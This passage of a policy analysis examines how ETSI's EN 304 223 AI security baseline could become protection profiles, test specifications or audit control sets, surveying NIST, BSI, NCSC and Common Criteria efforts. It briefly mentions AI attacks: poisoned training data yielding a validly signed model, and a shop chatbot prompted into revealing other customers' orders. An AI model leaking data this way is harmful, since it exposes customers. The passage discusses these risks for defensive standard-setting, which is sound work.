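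### A platform as a "System Operator"

Annex F also gives the platform the role of "System Operator". EN 304 223 (ETSI, 2025) uses this term only for organisations. A platform is equipment, so it can't carry out due diligence on a supplier, agree a contract or decide how a company uses its customers' data. The role also doesn't fit the annex's own table, because two of the linked provisions, 5.1.2-3 and 5.2.2-3, place duties only on developers.

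ETSI probably meant that a platform helps system operators carry out their duties, which would be useful to document. For instance, a hospital could rely on its platform to record events and protect the logs, but would still have to decide who reads them and how to respond to an intrusion. The literal wording could lead the hospital to think that buying a conforming platform fulfils its duties as an operator.

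The annex would be clearer if, for each provision, it named the responsible organisation, the platform feature that helps, and the work that remains. It could also clarify the position of a company that only makes servers. Such a company neither creates nor deploys AI systems, so it doesn't seem to fit any of the roles in EN 304 223 that carry most of the duties.

### What a narrower product type achieves

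Most of the platform specification concerns technical features of the product, whereas few provisions of EN 304 223 do. ETSI could be this specific because every platform has startup software, administrator accounts and accelerators to protect. But the specification lacks assumptions, a rationale and tests, even though it covers a narrow product type. NIAP had supplied assumptions and tests for similar hardware a month earlier, so the type of product doesn't explain their absence.

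Narrowing the product type to the platform also leaves out many AI-specific risks. Suppose the model behind the online shop's chatbot ran on a platform that met all of ETSI's requirements and recommendations. The platform would stop its other customers from accessing the model and would detect a tampered model file. But if the model's developer had unknowingly trained it on poisoned data, the file would have a valid signature and the platform would run it. And if the shop let the chatbot read every customer's orders, someone might still prompt it to reveal them.

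Two of ETSI's recommendations might help with such attacks. Inference attack detection could catch some malicious messages, and isolating prompts could stop some hidden instructions. Testing either measure would require the same agreed attacks and pass marks as testing the model. The platform specification doesn't cover whether a model refuses to write malware, which orders a chatbot may read, or when a person has to approve its actions. Those depend on the model and the application, which would need their own requirements.

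## Ways to turn the baseline into reusable requirement sets

There are four ways to add what EN 304 223 lacks as a protection profile. They differ in who does the work and how much of the standard they keep.

| Route | Who would have to act | What they would have to write |
|---|---|---|
| Protection profile for one type of AI product | A technical community, and a national scheme willing to certify products against the profile | The product's boundary, threats, assumptions, exact requirements and tests |
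| AI module or package for existing profiles | The owners of those profiles, such as NIAP | AI threats and requirements that fit the existing profile, with tests |
| Test specification with a label or self-declaration | ETSI for the tests, and a government or industry body for the label | Test cases, forms for suppliers, and a rule on who may claim what |
| Control set checked by audit | A standards agency for the controls, and accredited auditors | Minimum contents, frequencies, and rules on what evidence to sample |

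### A protection profile for one AI product type

The online shop's chatbot would be a good subject for a first protection profile, because many businesses buy something similar and ordinary software can enforce much of its security. But EN 304 223 supplies less of the profile's content than you might expect from its 72 provisions.

Two of the standard's nine technical functions, publishing hashes and checking inputs, don't apply to this chatbot because the shop neither releases nor designs a model. A third, separate development environments, would become evidence about the developer. That leaves six to look for in the product: two on human oversight, and one each on permissions, recovery, event logs and a record of changes to the system prompt. Only the one on permissions does much to stop a customer from obtaining someone else's orders, so the technical community would have to write the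 most important requirements itself.

Most of the 37 duties would drop out or become assumptions that the laboratory doesn't check, because they don't fall on the developer alone.

Industry can write the profile instead of a government. Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) describes how an industry association did this for chips and the German Federal Office for Information Security certified the result.

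As of late 2026, there appears to be no certified protection profile for AI products and no technical community to write one. In March, CCUF listed AI only as an area for a potential new community. The agenda of that autumn's International Common Criteria Conference, ICCC (2026), includes progress reports from the communities for biometrics, network devices, databases, drive encryption and printers, but none for AI. It also includes a French proposal, from the national cybersecurity agency and a testing company, for evaluating products that contain AI.

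The closest thing to a profile is a proposal that Ilyes Azouani of the French laboratory CLR Labs presented at the conference on 1 October. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes it as a modular profile for machine-learning systems in general. CLR Labs proposes conventional vulnerability analysis and penetration testing aimed at AI-specific assets, whereas AI evaluations usually concentrate on attacking the model. Two laboratories would probably agree more often on tests like these than on jailbreaks. However, the model's own decisions might get less scrutiny, and a profile for all machine learning would have to cover the same variety of systems that makes EN 304 223 so general.

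The proposal takes its list of assets from *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC. The draft went out for public enquiry in May 2026, with publication forecast for January 2027. Its stated aim is to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves a given security goal. ETSI's EN 304 223 has no such criteria, so profile writers may borrow more from prEN 18282 than from the ETSI standard.

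### An AI module or package for existing profiles

A module would save a technical community from rewriting existing requirements. For example, NIAP's profile for application software covers default passwords and encrypted connections, so a chatbot module could focus on what the chatbot may retrieve, which actions it may trigger and what it must log.

The module wouldn't fit easily, though, because NIAP's profile assumes well-meaning users, which doesn't suit a public chatbot. NIAP would have to change the assumption, or the module would have to treat customers as outsiders instead of users. Under exact conformance, NIAP would also have to permit the module before a supplier could claim it.

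A package is easier to fit because it can be very small. The draft requirement for a signed list of model hashes could become a package with almost no changes, and profiles for applications and servers could both use it. SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, notes that predefined packages reduce the effort and errors involved in writing profiles. But the package on hashes would cover only one of the 72 provisions, and a module leaves out the same organisational duties as a full profile.

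ISO project 26160, which started in February 2026, will add notes on how evaluators should apply the existing assurance requirements to AI. ISO is also considering a new class of functional requirements for AI, so that authors don't each have to invent their own. A working group has prepared a draft, but the project is at an early stage, and no AI module or package seems to have come out yet.

### A test specification with a label or self-declaration

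A test specification can have an entry for every provision in EN 304 223, including those on documents and duties, so this route keeps more of the standard than the others. The evidence for meeting some provisions would be weak. For example, a buyer relying on a self-declaration has only the supplier's word that staff read the logs.

ETSI's planned specification for assessing conformity, TS 104 216, would supply the tests, but there was no sign of it by early December 2026. No label for EN 304 223 seems to exist either.

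Another model the UK could copy is its separate voluntary code for software vendors, which uses a method the NCSC calls principles-based assurance. The NCSC breaks each principle into claims that would be true of an ideal vendor, and a vendor meets the principle if it can support all the claims. Crowell & Moring's *AI and cybersecurity under the spotlight* explains that vendors can use a self-assessment form internally or show it to customers, and that the government is creating a certification scheme based on the same process.

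The NCSC has extended the method to connected products, which approved test facilities can examine. Its *Cyber Resilience Testing Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) sets out claims for a "commodity" threat, roughly an attacker with widely available tools, and concentrates on a product's software. Developers who expect stronger attackers should ask the NCSC or a test facility about assessing the hardware too. EN 304 223 would benefit from a similar statement of the threat it assumes and the parts of a system it focuses on.

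A claim for the AI code might be that the supplier can find out who changed a system prompt and when. An assessor would pick a recent change and ask for the record. There appear to be no published claims of this kind for AI, although the UK government designed the code's implementation guide partly to support specifications for future assurance and certification programmes.

It's also unclear how long such evidence would stay valid. In *Assurance by Principle* (2024), a study of the NCSC's method, RISCS says it is difficult to decide whether developers should have to keep their documentation up to date. It expects that requiring updates would discourage adoption, at least at first. If nobody updates an AI product's documentation, it could describe a model that the supplier has already replaced.

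### Control sets checked by audit

EN 304 223 emphasises documents and duties, so it already resembles a list of controls for organisations. An auditor could start from a summary like law firm Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), which marks who is responsible for each duty in the UK code. For example, developers create an audit trail, while operators choose controls according to cost and risk tolerance.

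Unlike a protection profile, this route is weakest on provisions about the product. An auditor can confirm that a company tests its chatbots before release, but the audit doesn't show whether a particular chatbot resists attack.

NIST is developing control sets of this kind, called overlays. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. Many of the controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, and a companion volume explains how to assess each one through documents, interviews and tests. An overlay could, for instance, set how often staff need training, where ETSI's standard has only "regularly".

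NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes overlays for five cases:

- using and adapting generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI

The project's original name referred to "AI systems". NIST changed it in October 2026 because an executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

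Progress has been slow. When NIST updated the project's page that month, the page listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI. NIST (2026) was still asking for comments on the outline's structure and level of detail. Even so, the five cases are a better starting point for writing requirements than "AI models and systems", and a protection profile could reuse them.

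NIST is also drafting a profile, but it uses the word differently from Common Criteria. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) lists priorities for organisations that use AI or defend against it. NIST organises it by the outcomes in its Cybersecurity Framework, which describe what an organisation should achieve, so a laboratory couldn't evaluate a product against it. NIST planned to follow the preliminary draft of December 2025 with a full public draft in 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December that year.

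Germany is further ahead, with cloud providers, auditors and customers already using the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The AI catalogue adds criteria for machine learning, including robustness and data quality, to a general catalogue for cloud services, much as a module adds to a base profile. According to usd's *A5* (2026), BSI also published a draft audit framework for AI providers and operators in July 2026, with comments due by the end of August.

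### UK plans for assurance

The UK government is focusing mostly on the people who assess AI. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. DSIT chose to begin with the professionals because it thought the market wasn't mature enough for the other two. It left certifying AI products out of scope. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, has since left office, so the plan could change.

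A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, launched in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assessors need from their clients. The map would help with any of the four routes, because DSIT found that companies are often reluctant to show assessors their training data or models.

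Other pieces are in place or on the way:

- The national accreditation body, UKAS, is developing accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. This is an audit of the organisation.
- The government is paying for online training workshops on EN 304 223, which DSIT (2026) commissioned from the consultancy Frazer-Nash.
- The British Standards Institution appears to have launched commercial schemes in October. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports that they cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models and product risk management. Good performance isn't the same as security, since a chatbot can answer every question correctly and still leak orders.

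When asked in Parliament about independent security testing of AI that the public sector buys, a minister pointed to EN 304 223 and the security schedules in government contracts. Murray (2026) added in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government was "considering" how to support more assurance of specific products. This is the nearest the UK has come to a plan for evaluating AI products against the baseline, but it has no date, budget or named scheme.

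### The argument for profiles, premise by premise

The case for writing protection profiles for AI rests on three premises:

1. Products evaluated against the same profile have comparable results.
2. Many buyers can reuse one profile.
3. Other countries recognise the certificates, so a supplier needs only one evaluation.

#### Comparable results

Unlike EN 304 223, a profile would give two suppliers of chatbots the same tests and the same pass marks.

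But suppliers would then have a reason to design their products just to pass the tests. Suppose one supplier trains its chatbot to spot the types of attack in the profile, while another redesigns its software so that the chatbot can't reach other customers' orders. Both get the same certificate, although the second supplier's product is much safer against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Exact conformance makes this worse, because the second supplier can't claim credit for a protection the profile doesn't mention.

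A well-written profile would reduce the problem by requiring the restriction on orders. Common Criteria evaluators also search for vulnerabilities and run penetration tests, which are harder to prepare for than a fixed list. The danger is greater where experts don't yet agree on good practice. DSIT warns in its roadmap that certifying assurance processes could imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and a pass mark for jailbreaks could do the same. Buyers also shouldn't rely on a certificate alone, and Canada's cybersecurity agency tells them on its Common Criteria page to weigh other factors, such as the vendor's reputation.

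The incentive to do only what the assessor checks applies just as much to labels and audits as to profiles, so it is a better argument for choosing requirements carefully than for leaving them vague.

#### Reuse by buyers

A small council that wants a chatbot for planning applications probably has nobody who can write its security requirements. If a protection profile existed, the council could cite it in its tender and ask for a certificate. Many other councils could cite the same profile, which would justify the work of writing it.

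This works only if enough suppliers get certified, and evaluation is slow and expensive. DSIT cites a 2021 survey in which Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. A supplier that releases a new version every three months would release two to four more before receiving its certificate. The organisers of a workshop at the 2026 conference also said that certification slows good products down, though they were selling help with it.

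Evaluation costs would hurt small suppliers most, and a council might find that only the largest companies could bid. A German scheme limits the laboratory's time in advance, which makes the cost more predictable but the examination shallower. For a cheap chatbot that handles no personal data, a self-declaration is probably enough. The expense is easier to justify for products that handle medical records or payments, where one serious breach could cost far more than an evaluation.

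#### Recognition across borders

Unlike a Common Criteria certificate, an audit or label is not automatically recognized abroad, and each country may add its own tests, as Germany did for consumer devices.

The international recognition arrangement has limits, though. Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* says that the review process for international profiles covers assurance only up to EAL 2. The supporting document, which contains the evaluation activities, must also pass a review before evaluations against the profile qualify for recognition. An AI community would therefore have to get its test methods approved as well as its requirements. Even well-established profiles evidently have trouble with mutual recognition, since the 2026 conference ended with a panel on whether it was "getting any better".

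Changes to the product are a more basic problem. A chatbot certificate recognised by thirty countries wouldn't help a buyer whose supplier had since replaced the model. The Common Criteria community is working on how to handle product updates in general. Conference sessions covered an ISO method for managing patches and Canada's monitoring of products after certification. These should help with updates to the code around a model, but not with retraining.

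An official of Italy's cybersecurity agency raised a broader doubt at the conference about whether it still makes sense to certify products in the same way, according to ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026).

One option is to put the model outside the boundary of the evaluated product. The certificate would then cover permission checks, logs and encryption, and it could remain valid if the model changed. It wouldn't cover the model's own resistance to manipulation, so the profile would have to assume that an attacker can make the model produce anything and require the surrounding software to limit the damage. That assumption would be demanding but realistic for a chatbot that reads text from strangers.

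### Why a baseline's authors may prefer breadth

DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed requirements for all AI technologies and for several groups in the supply chain. The UK code was not intended to be a protection profile. A profile for chatbots would have given a bank nothing to apply to its fraud detector, and it would have left out duties that prevent real attacks, such as training staff, checking suppliers and planning for incidents. For a company that has done nothing about AI security, a broad list of sensible duties is probably more useful than a precise test of one product.

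DSIT also planned for narrower documents later. Its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), which reported the results of the 2024 consultation, describes DSIT's codes of practice as a series that starts with advice for every organisation and moves towards specific products and sectors as the risk rises.

Experience in other industries supports this order. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, interviewed experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and assessment methods. If attacks and pass marks had been chosen too early, for instance in 2023, they would have been hard to change once buyers had put them into contracts.

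Flexibility also makes it easier to persuade companies to adopt a voluntary document, because a firm can start with the provisions it can afford and improve later. Under a protection profile, a product that fails one requirement gets no certificate.

These are good reasons to publish a broad baseline first, but not to delay the narrower documents until everyone has adopted it. CDEI advised starting to discuss certification early, in parallel with the standards, so that the two would fit together. Baseline writers can do some of this work with little effort by marking which provisions concern the product, naming one responsible party for each, and asking a laboratory to try out the wording before publication.
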